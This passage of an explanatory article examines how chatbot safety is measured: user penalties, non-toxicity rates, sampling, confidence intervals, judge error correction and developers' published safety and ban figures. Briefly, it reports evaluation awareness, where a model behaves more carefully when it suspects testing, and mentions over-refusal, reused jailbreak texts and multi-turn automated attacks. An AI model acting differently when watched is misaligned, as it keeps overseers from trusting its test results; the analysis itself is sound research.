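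In the following week, first-time offenders just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments and had 0.23 further interventions against them on average. Deletion with a warning reduced comments by 4.6 and interventions by 0.12. Interventions therefore fell by about half, but people also wrote about a third less, so the rate fell by 26%, from about 1.8 to 1.3 interventions per 100 comments. Over three or four weeks, commenting partly recovered while the reduction in interventions held steady, which is better evidence that people had changed how they wrote.

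Users may need to know that they have broken a rule before they change their behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half the users without telling the people who wrote it. The first filter assessed comments only after someone reported them, and cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how much offensive content people wrote or how often they visited.

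Most participants wrote nothing offensive, so the trials were much better at measuring what people saw than what they wrote. In the first trial, users averaged 0.013 offensive comments in the following month with the filter and 0.012 without it. Users varied so much that the trial could have missed a reduction of a quarter. Still, a chatbot operator that silently replaces bad replies should not expect this to make its users politer.

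The evidence on bans concerns whole communities more than individuals. Gleason and colleagues summarise two studies of Reddit. After Reddit closed several communities in 2015, many of their members stopped posting, and those who stayed used 80% less hate speech. After a later closure of about 2,000 communities, 15.6% of the participants left Reddit, while about 5% of those who remained became more toxic. Banning someone who insults a chatbot in private could work quite differently, because it doesn't break up an audience as closing a forum does.

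### Why flags fall after a penalty

An ineffective penalty can appear to work, partly because some people leave. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that 30% of Wikipedia editors blocked for more than a day quit within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. The two groups reoffended at similar rates. Administrators may give longer blocks for worse conduct, so this comparison could hide some benefit of longer blocks. It still shows how a harsher penalty could reduce an operator's flags by driving people away.

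Some penalised users open new accounts, as on Roblox, or change their wording, as SimSimi's users did when they respelled blocked messages. Suppose 1,000 penalised users each send two abusive messages a week and the classifier catches 90% of them, producing 1,800 flags a week. After the penalty, 300 users leave and 100 move to new accounts. The other 600 send as many abusive messages as before but disguise the wording, so the classifier catches only 60% of them. The original accounts now produce 720 flags a week, a fall of 60%, even though none of the users who kept them has become less abusive.

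The fourth cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Operators penalise people at their worst, and most would have calmed down anyway. If 1,000 users each send an average of one abusive message a week, varying randomly from week to week, and the operator warns everyone who sends three or more in a week, about 80 people get a warning. They sent an average of 3.3 abusive messages that week. The next week they will average one, a fall of 70%, even if the warning has no effect. The fall is smaller for persistent offenders. Among people who average three abusive messages a week, those warned under the same rule have just sent 4.2 on average, so the apparent fall is 28%.

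A comparison group helps separate a penalty's effect from users calming down on their own, because its members calm down too. On Roblox, 73% of users with their first offence in a month stayed out of trouble after a one-hour suspension, compared with 75% after a one-day suspension. An operator that suspended everyone for a day might have credited the suspension with the full 75%, although the extra length added only about two points.

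A chatbot operator could run the missing experiment on penalties for ordinary insults, where withholding a penalty puts nobody in danger. It would record strikes for everyone but penalise only a random half of those who reached the limit. It would then follow people across their accounts, separately count those who left, and have human reviewers read a sample of unflagged messages to catch disguised abuse. The experiment would need about 9,300 offenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the first Roblox test.

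## How a non-toxicity rate is calculated

A non-toxicity rate is the share of a chatbot's replies in some sample that the judges considered not toxic. If 99.56% of replies are safe, as Scatter Lab reported for Luda in 2022, then 0.44% are unsafe, or about one in 227. That sounds rare, but some people exchange hundreds of messages a day with a companion chatbot. In the test that accompanied the figure, the share of users who had more than 300 conversations on their first day rose by 67%, according to Lee, who probably means exchanges of messages. If every reply had the same independent 0.44% chance of being unsafe, a user who received 300 replies would have a 73% chance of at least one unsafe reply:

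1 − 0.9956³⁰⁰ = 0.73.

Unsafe replies are not independent, and the 0.44% itself depends on what the developer counted, which replies it sampled and who judged them.

### Replies, conversations and users

A developer can count unsafe replies, conversations that contain at least one, or users who receive at least one. Suppose 1,000 users have 5,000 conversations with a chatbot in one week and receive 100,000 replies. Of these, 440 are unsafe, and they occur in 150 conversations with 40 users.

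| Unit | Total | Unsafe, or with an unsafe reply | Non-toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 100,000 | 440 | 99.56% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 150 | 97.0% |
| User | 1,000 | 40 | 96.0% |

All three rates are correct, but a developer that wants a favorable result will prefer to count replies. The rates also differ in real data from the audit by Zeng and colleagues, where 4.96% of user messages were flagged but 6.82% of conversations were, even though the conversations averaged fewer than two user messages.

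Social networks can count views instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of all views that went to content that breaks its rules. Counting views makes little difference for a private chatbot, because usually only one person sees each reply. It matters more for Grok's public replies on X, because a rate per reply gives a hateful reply seen by millions the same weight as one nobody read.

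### Which replies the developer samples

Heavy users receive more replies than other users, so they count for more in a random sample of replies. If the developer instead picks users at random and takes one reply from each, every user counts equally. Suppose 10% of users receive 60% of the replies, and 0.7% of the replies they receive are unsafe, compared with 0.05% for everyone else. The non-toxicity rate is 99.56% in a random sample of replies and about 99.89% in a sample with one reply per user. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that WildChat's free chatbots did not have the same rate limits as an ordinary ChatGPT account, which may be one reason why WildChat resembles heavy users' traffic.

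The developer must also decide whether blocked replies count. Take the output filter that Hu and colleagues tested, which caught 16 of 46 harmful replies and also blocked 104 harmless ones. A developer could report any of these rates from that one test:

| What the rate covers | Harmful | Total | Share not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft the model wrote | 46 | 1,250 | 96.3% |
| Only replies that passed the filter | 30 | 1,130 | 97.3% |
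| Every turn, with blocked replies counted as safe | 30 | 1,250 | 97.6% |

The rate for drafts measures the model, while the other two rates measure the whole system. If blocked replies count as safe, a filter that blocked every reply would score 100%.

Judges often disagree, so the rule for combining their verdicts can change the result considerably. Suppose 1% of replies are borderline, the rest are plainly harmless, and each of three judges has a 30% chance of objecting to a borderline reply. The non-toxicity rate is about 99.34% if one objection is enough to make a reply unsafe, and about 99.78% if it takes two.

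### A few users receive most of the unsafe replies

Unsafe replies cluster because some users ask for them. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that toxicity was often high at the start of a conversation, when users explicitly requested toxic content, and that many of these users left once the model refused. People also share prompts that work, and copied prompts are likely to produce similar replies. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, 37.4% of the flagged messages were exact copies of an earlier flagged message, and users sent one jailbreak text 191 times.

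This changes what a 99.56% non-toxicity rate means for an individual user. Suppose 5% of users keep asking for toxic content and 8% of the replies they receive are unsafe. To keep the overall unsafe rate at 0.44%, the rate for everyone else must be about 0.04%. After 300 replies, nearly everyone in the first group will have received an unsafe reply, compared with only 12% of the others. Across all users the chance is 16%, not the 73% that would result if unsafe replies were spread evenly.

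Neither number is a good measure of harm, because neither distinguishes a user who requests a racist joke and gets one from a user who mentions a disability and is insulted. A developer could report the two cases separately by checking whether the user had asked for the content.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample can contain more or fewer unsafe replies than usual by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The formula in many textbooks is

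*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the unsafe share in the sample and *n* is the number of replies. It works badly for rare events. With one unsafe reply in 250, it gives a range from −0.4% to 1.2%, and a negative rate is impossible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its faults go well beyond such extreme cases and that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe cannot be trusted. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one.

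The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. Its limits, as given in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The lower limit can never be negative. The table applies it to three samples with nearly the same unsafe share.

| Unsafe replies | Replies in sample | Non-toxicity rate | 95% interval for the unsafe rate |
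|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 99.60% | 0.07% to 2.2% |
| 11 | 2,500 | 99.56% | 0.25% to 0.79% |
| 110 | 25,000 | 99.56% | 0.37% to 0.53% |

The sample of 2,500 replies would support the claim that Luda met Scatter Lab's target of 99% safe replies, but the sample of 250 would not. At an observed rate of 99.56%, it takes roughly 1,200 replies for the whole confidence interval to be above 99%. Reporting the rate to two decimal places doesn't prove that the sample was that large, since one unsafe reply in 225 also gives a rate of 99.56%.

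A chatbot may produce unsafe replies even if a sample contains none. If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the chance of *n* safe replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the unsafe rate with 95% confidence and call this the rule of three. After 250 replies with none unsafe, the unsafe rate could still be as high as 1.2%. It takes 300 replies with none unsafe to support a non-toxicity rate of 99%, and about 680 to support 99.56%.

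These intervals assume that the developer drew each reply separately at random. If it drew whole conversations or users, the intervals are too narrow, because 25 replies from one user provide less information than 25 replies from different users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in language model tests with several questions about each passage. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

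For groups of equal size *m*, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between replies in the same group. Suppose the 2,500 replies were 25 from each of 100 users, with a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 3.4 times as large, so the sample would be worth only about 735 independent replies. The interval would widen from 0.25%–0.79% to about 0.16%–1.24%, and the developer could no longer claim to have met a 99% target.

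*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A correct confidence interval would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported one.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the sample but not for mistakes by the judge, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model. Correcting for those mistakes requires the judge's recall and its specificity, the share of harmless items it correctly passes. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate.

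Let *t* be the true unsafe rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. The judge flags some of the unsafe replies correctly and some of the harmless ones by mistake, so the flagged rate *q* is

*q* = *rt* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges. The table shows the result for a judge with 60% recall that flags 0.5% of replies.

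| Specificity | Estimated true unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83% |
| 99.8% | 0.50% |
| 99.6% | 0.17% |
| 99.5% | 0% |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity triples the estimate. If specificity were below 99.5%, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the judge's measured specificity is wrong or that the flagged share was low by chance.

Specificity matters this much because nearly all the items are harmless, which is also why precision was low in the earlier example with 100,000 messages. For content that makes up 0.1% of views, Dobi and colleagues calculate that a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would overstate the rate by 90%. Pinterest therefore words its instructions to the judging model to keep false positives low. It reports uncorrected rates as long as the false positive rate is below about a tenth of the measured rate. By that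 standard, a measured unsafe rate of 0.44% would need correction if the judge wrongly flagged at least about one in 2,300 harmless replies.

Developers have to estimate recall and specificity from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues include it in the interval. In simplified form, with *n* replies in the main sample, *m*₀ hand-labelled harmless replies and *m*₁ hand-labelled unsafe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is

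[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *s* − 1)².

Suppose the judge flags 0.5% of 100,000 replies, and its accuracy is checked on 1,000 harmless and 100 unsafe replies labelled by people. If its estimated recall is 60% and its estimated specificity is 99.8%, the corrected rate of unsafe replies is 0.50%, plus or minus 0.47 percentage points. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate, so having people label more harmless replies would narrow the margin much more than running the judge on another million replies.

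The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the replies it is measuring as on the ones people labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. The formula divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident result that ranked them in the wrong order. To show that a new chatbot is safer than the old one, a developer should therefore have people label replies from both.

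### A judge's errors on GitHub

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) is a good example of how to report a judge's errors. A small language model labelled 124,757 discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it, as toxic or non-toxic. A second program picked out 1,874 discussions where the label seemed doubtful. Two of the researchers read those and changed 169 labels, nearly all from non-toxic to toxic. The final count was 946 toxic discussions, or 0.76%.

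To estimate how many mistakes remained, the researchers read 5,000 of the discussions that the program had not picked out. Of the 4,800 that the model had labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic (0.083%, 95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). Of the 200 that it had labelled toxic, 7 were non-toxic (3.5%, 95% interval 1.42% to 7.07%).

The paper calls these the false negative and false positive rates, but they are the shares of wrong labels among discussions the model labelled non-toxic and toxic. The correction formula needs the shares of wrong labels among truly toxic and truly harmless discussions, so these numbers would give a wrong answer. They still allow an estimate of recall, the share of toxic discussions that the procedure found. Across about 122,000 discussions, even an error rate of 0.083% means the final count probably missed about 100 toxic ones, or between 28 and 260 over the whole interval.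 If about 920 of the 946 toxic labels are correct, the procedure found roughly 90% of toxic discussions, with a plausible range from 78% to 97%.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a much larger model, Nemotron-3-Super, on 898 discussions that people had labelled. It flagged only 101 of the 202 toxic discussions and none of the 696 harmless ones. Its measured specificity was therefore 100%, but by the rule of three its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.43%. If a judge like this flagged 0.44% of a chatbot's replies as unsafe, almost all of those flags could be false.

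### Sampling rare events more efficiently

People who label a random sample spend most of their time on harmless replies. With an unsafe rate of 0.44%, they would read 2,500 replies to find about 11 unsafe ones. Stratified sampling makes better use of their time. The developer divides the replies into groups, called strata, by how risky a classifier thinks they are, samples the risky group more heavily, and then weights each group by its true share of the traffic:

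*p* = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂.

Suppose a classifier gives 2% of replies a high score and the other 98% a low score, and that 15% of the high-scoring replies and 0.143% of the low-scoring ones are unsafe. The overall unsafe rate is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 0.143% = 0.44%. If people label 500 high-scoring and 2,000 low-scoring replies, they will find about 78 unsafe ones. The margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 5,600 replies to be as precise.

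Both the weights and the low-scoring group are essential. Without the weights, the share of unsafe replies in this sample would be 3.1% instead of 0.44%. The low-scoring group contains about a third of all unsafe replies in this example, so a developer that skipped it would report 0.30%. Developers are most tempted to skip it when the classifier that sorts the replies is also the chatbot's filter, because the unsafe replies the filter misses would then be left out of the chatbot's safety rate too.

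Pinterest goes further by giving each item its own chance of selection. The chance rises with the item's views and risk score, and a small constant lets even the lowest-scoring items be picked. Dividing each selected item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection removes the bias towards risky items. According to Dobi and colleagues, the system has run daily for over a year. If the risk model gets worse, the estimate should become less precise but not biased.

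### Tests built on provoking prompts

Researchers who cannot see a chatbot's traffic can write or collect prompts that are likely to produce toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, created the best-known early test of this kind. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four ranges of the Perspective API's toxicity score, and cut them in half. A language model had to continue the first half 25 times, and Perspective scored the continuations. The researchers reported two measures:

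- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%, meaning that half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of 2.7% would be enough to produce that 50%. By the same calculation, a chatbot with a non-toxicity rate of 99.56% would have a toxicity probability of about 10%. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with the number of continuations, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, so results based on 25 continuations are not comparable with results based on 5.

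These results are out of date because the models were raw text predictors without the safety training of current chatbots. The measures are still used, but not always with the same meaning. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score over several outputs, which differs from Gehman and colleagues' definition.

Like the benchmarks for classifiers, a test with provoking prompts does not measure how often users encounter toxicity, but researchers can use it to compare two versions of a system on the same prompts. For example, Gehman and colleagues found that banning a list of slurs and swearwords lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%.

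### When the scorer changes

Comparing results over time also requires the classifier to stay the same. Jigsaw, the Google company that runs Perspective, retrained the model without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), gives the fall as 49%, but it is 46% by these counts.

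If a chatbot's unsafe replies were affected in the same way, its non-toxicity rate would rise from 99.18% to 99.56% without any change in what it wrote. Comparisons between models also became less reliable. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, including some first scored only months earlier, and one of OpenAI's models moved from 35th place to 23rd.

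*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and describes further problems. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation, so a long reply that turned abusive near the end could pass as safe. Many researchers also converted its scores into yes-or-no labels without reporting the threshold they used.

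Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective-based rate by rescoring the replies, or calculate a new one with the same scorer. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a replacement with the final version, but not with earlier ones.

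A developer that has relied on Perspective can connect its old figures to new ones by scoring the same replies with both Perspective and its replacement before Perspective closes. The replacement's scores could also change later, since providers such as OpenAI plan to keep upgrading their moderation models. Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers whose weights researchers can download and keep. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that anyone using an outside scorer keep a fixed set of texts and score it again with every new measurement. If the scores for those texts have changed, the earlier replies need rescoring before anyone compares the rates.

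## Safety figures that developers publish about their own chatbots

Several companies have published safety figures for their own chatbots, such as Scatter Lab's 99.56% for Lee Luda 2.0. Each company decided what to count, who judged it and when to announce the result.

### The published figures

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs-down and choose a reason. According to Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users at first flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate. Three days later, Meta reported 0.11%.

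Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying Snapchat subscribers in early 2023. About six weeks later, Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023) reported that 0.01% of the chatbot's replies were "non-conforming". Snap also announced that it would use OpenAI's moderation service to grade the severity of harmful messages, and would temporarily restrict access for people who misused the chatbot. The early version of My AI and BlenderBot 3 are no longer current, but their figures are still useful because they are simple rates for live conversations.

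Large developers now publish a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, with each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's cards cover harmless response rates and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A month earlier it had reported that Claude Fable 5 had very low over-refusal but gave worse answers than before about suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely fixed this by changing the Claude app's instructions to the model.

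Kakao, the company behind KakaoTalk, announced in August 2026 that two of its small models had ranked first overall in a safety comparison with models of similar size, as Asia Economy reported in *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

| Chatbot or model | Date | Published result | Sample | Judge | Definition | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
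| Lee Luda 2.0, Scatter Lab | October 2022 | 99.56% of replies safe | Random sample of replies | Not named | Not given | Sample size |
| BlenderBot 3, Meta | August 2022 | 0.16%, then 0.11%, of replies flagged | 260,000 replies for the second figure | Users who gave feedback | Each user's own view | Bad replies that nobody flagged |
| My AI, Snap | April 2023 | 0.01% of replies non-conforming | Live replies | Not named | Snap's list, from violence to bullying | Sample size |
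| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | Safe completion on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult test conversations | OpenAI's graders | OpenAI's policies | Ordinary traffic |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | July 2026 | High harmless response rates, low over-refusal | Harmful and harmless test requests | Anthropic | Anthropic's policies | Ordinary traffic |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | June 2026 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Live sessions | Anthropic's safeguards | Topics such as cybersecurity | Share of triggers that were wrong |
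| Kanana-2, Kakao | August 2026 | First among models of similar size | Kakao's tests | Kakao's own platform | Harmfulness, bias and other factors | Ordinary traffic |

### Samples, definitions and judges

Neither Scatter Lab nor Snap said how many replies it had checked. The omission matters more for Snap because its rate is so low. If Snap's reviewers read 10,000 replies and found one non-conforming reply, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.06%. Measuring a rate of 0.01% to within a fifth of its value would take about a million replies. A team would struggle to read that many in six weeks, so software may have picked out suspicious replies first, in which case the count would leave out any non-conforming replies that the software missed.

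Snap also wrote its own definition of "non-conforming", which covers any text that refers to violence, illegal drugs, bullying or biased statements, among other things. A reply about a war film would be non-conforming by that definition. Snap listed films and games among the most popular subjects, so it is hard to believe that only one reply in 10,000 mentioned violence. The reviewers probably applied a narrower rule than the one Snap published.

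A Snap spokesperson told Vice that 99.5% of My AI's replies followed the company's community guidelines. The remaining 0.5% is 50 times the rate in Snap's post. The chatbot, the definition or the sample may have changed between the two analyses, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Snap didn't publish enough about either figure for readers to tell which explanation is right.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) at Meta analysed 2.76 million replies from the first three and a half months of the chatbot BlenderBot 3. Users had flagged 0.10% of the replies as inappropriate. To check the users' judgments, the researchers had paid raters assess a sample, with three people per reply and a majority vote. The raters found 1.1% inappropriate, eleven times the rate that users had flagged.

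Many of the users' flags were also doubtful, since the raters called 45.8% of the flagged replies good. If at most 54.2% of the flags were right, users reported no more than about 5% of the replies that the raters would have called inappropriate. One reason is that only 31% of users gave any feedback. But even if those users received 31% of the replies and supplied all the flags, they flagged only about 0.3% of the replies they received, so most people who got an inappropriate reply evidently didn't report it.

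Kakao made both the models and the platform that scored them. A company that trains a model to avoid what it considers harmful, then tests for the same things, will tend to give that model a good score, so Kakao could have come first without cheating.

OpenAI and Anthropic also do most of their own judging. OpenAI describes an automatic grader that checks for unsafe output and needless refusals. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. In one test of hacking skill, each model had to capture a secret code to prove that an attack worked, and then judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended weakness. Outsiders could check any of these judges by relabelling a random sample of replies, including ones that the judge had passed.

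### Tests in place of live traffic

OpenAI built its main safety test for GPT-6 Astra around cases its existing models were handling badly, because those models had nearly reached the top score on its older tests. It also ran the test without the safeguards that surround the model in normal use. Both choices should make the model look worse than the product people use, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

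A model's score will also overstate how safely it treats ordinary users if it behaves more carefully when it suspects it is being tested. In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, limits what its alignment tests can show.

Tests of single requests are a poor measure of how a chatbot handles a user who keeps trying. Anthropic's high harmless response rates for Opus 5 come from single requests, and it reports on longer conversations separately. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker makes repeated attempts, adjusting its approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the others, it would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 attempts in a row.

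### Averages and wrongful blocks

BlenderBot 3's rate of inappropriate replies averaged 1.1% but differed greatly between conversations. Xu and colleagues compared conversations in which the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages with the rest. Raters judged 2.4% of replies inappropriate in the first group and 0.59% in the second. The first group contained 29% of all replies but about 62% of the inappropriate ones. Some of this gap may be circular, because a rude reply from the chatbot could help to put a conversation in the first group. Users' own flag rates were almost the same in both groups, at 0.104% and 0.099%, so Meta's original method would not have detected the gap.

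The live rates for Luda, BlenderBot 3 and My AI don't include wrongful blocks. Anthropic came closer to reporting them for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some queries to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it did not say how often. The amount of real misuse limits how many of these interventions can be right. For example, if safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and only 1% involved misuse, at least three quarters of the interventions would be mistakes.

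Over-refusal scores fill only part of this gap, because they depend on which harmless requests the developer puts in the test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled real sessions about cybersecurity, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. The operator of a companion chatbot could use the same method to measure how often its filter blocks harmless banter.

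### Figures timed to a launch

Lee reported that Scatter Lab announced its 99.56% figure the day before Luda 2.0 opened to the public. According to Fortune (2022), Meta published its first figure the day BlenderBot 3 went online and its second the following Monday, after a weekend of controversy over the chatbot's replies. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release.

Publishing safety figures at launch is sensible because people need them before they start using a product, but the first users may behave differently from later ones. The forum post about sexualising the original Luda appeared a week after its release, so a safety rate from the first six days would not have covered the wave of abuse that followed. A company can also postpone a launch until it has a good figure, or launch without publishing a bad one, so published figures are probably better than a representative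 sample would be.

Launch figures may also contain ordinary mistakes. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a public change log, a good practice for any developer that publishes safety figures.

### Counts of banned accounts

Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts every six months since February 2025, whether or not it is launching a new model. That month, Anthropic (2025) described bans, appeals and reversals as key transparency metrics. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's counts.

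| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

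Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. This does not show that users became eight times as abusive, or that Claude became any safer. Suppose a service has 10,000 abusive accounts and bans 30% of them. The number of bans can double for at least three reasons:

| Situation | Abusive accounts | Share banned | Bans | Abusive accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 7,000 |
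| Abuse doubles | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Detection improves | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Stricter rules cover twice as many accounts | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 | 14,000 |

The ban count is the same even though the service is worse in the second row and better in the third. In the last row, nobody has changed their behaviour, and the 14,000 remaining accounts include many that broke no rule before. The count would also rise if the service gained users, or if banned people opened new accounts and the company banned those too.

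Anthropic's description of its bans has also widened. At first it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025), and it did the same in its report on the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half, it added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported countries. Some of the 11.4 million bans may therefore be unrelated to abuse.

A breakdown by reason would make the count much more useful. Anthropic (2026) already breaks down its child safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matches with known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material.

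### Why few successful appeals need not mean few errors

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned only 0.37% of its bans, or about one in 270. That is not its error rate, because a wrongful ban appears in the figure only if the user appeals and the reviewer then recognises the mistake. Let *V* be the number of bans overturned, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If reviewers never reinstate anyone whose ban was justified, the number of wrongful bans is

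*W* = *V* / (*as*).

The table applies this to the 42,000 reversals.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row is closest. Anthropic received only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Wrongly banned people have more reason than others to appeal, but some will open a new account or switch to another chatbot instead. If many of the banned accounts belonged to automated programs, which seldom appeal, the error rate among human users would be higher than the rate for all bans.

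The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, from 3.3% to 10.6%. This may be because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or received fewer hopeless ones. A company could measure its errors directly by having fresh reviewers check a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 5% to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

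### The developers' case

Developers can fairly say that only they have the data. An outsider can send test prompts to a chatbot but cannot count what it writes to millions of people in private. Without the developer's figures, the public would have to rely on screenshots, as it did with Luda in 2021.

Privacy also limits what developers can disclose and sometimes what they can know. Meta (2026) describes an extreme case, a WhatsApp feature that runs on users' own devices and warns them about likely scams. Meta receives only approximate totals, such as the number of warnings. The system adds random noise to these totals to prevent anyone from learning about an individual, a method called differential privacy. Meta can use the totals to detect a sudden jump in warnings, but not to identify which warnings were wrong.

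With differential privacy, a company can publish useful counts without exposing anyone. A common version adds to the count a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale *k*/*ε*, where *k* is the most that one person can change the count and a smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. With *k* = 10 and *ε* = 1, the published count will be within about 30 of the true one 95% of the time. If 4,400 out of a million replies were unsafe, an error of 30 would change the rate of 0.44% by only 0.003 percentage points. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a sample size, a definition or a count of unsafe replies, though it is a good reason to withhold the conversations themselves.

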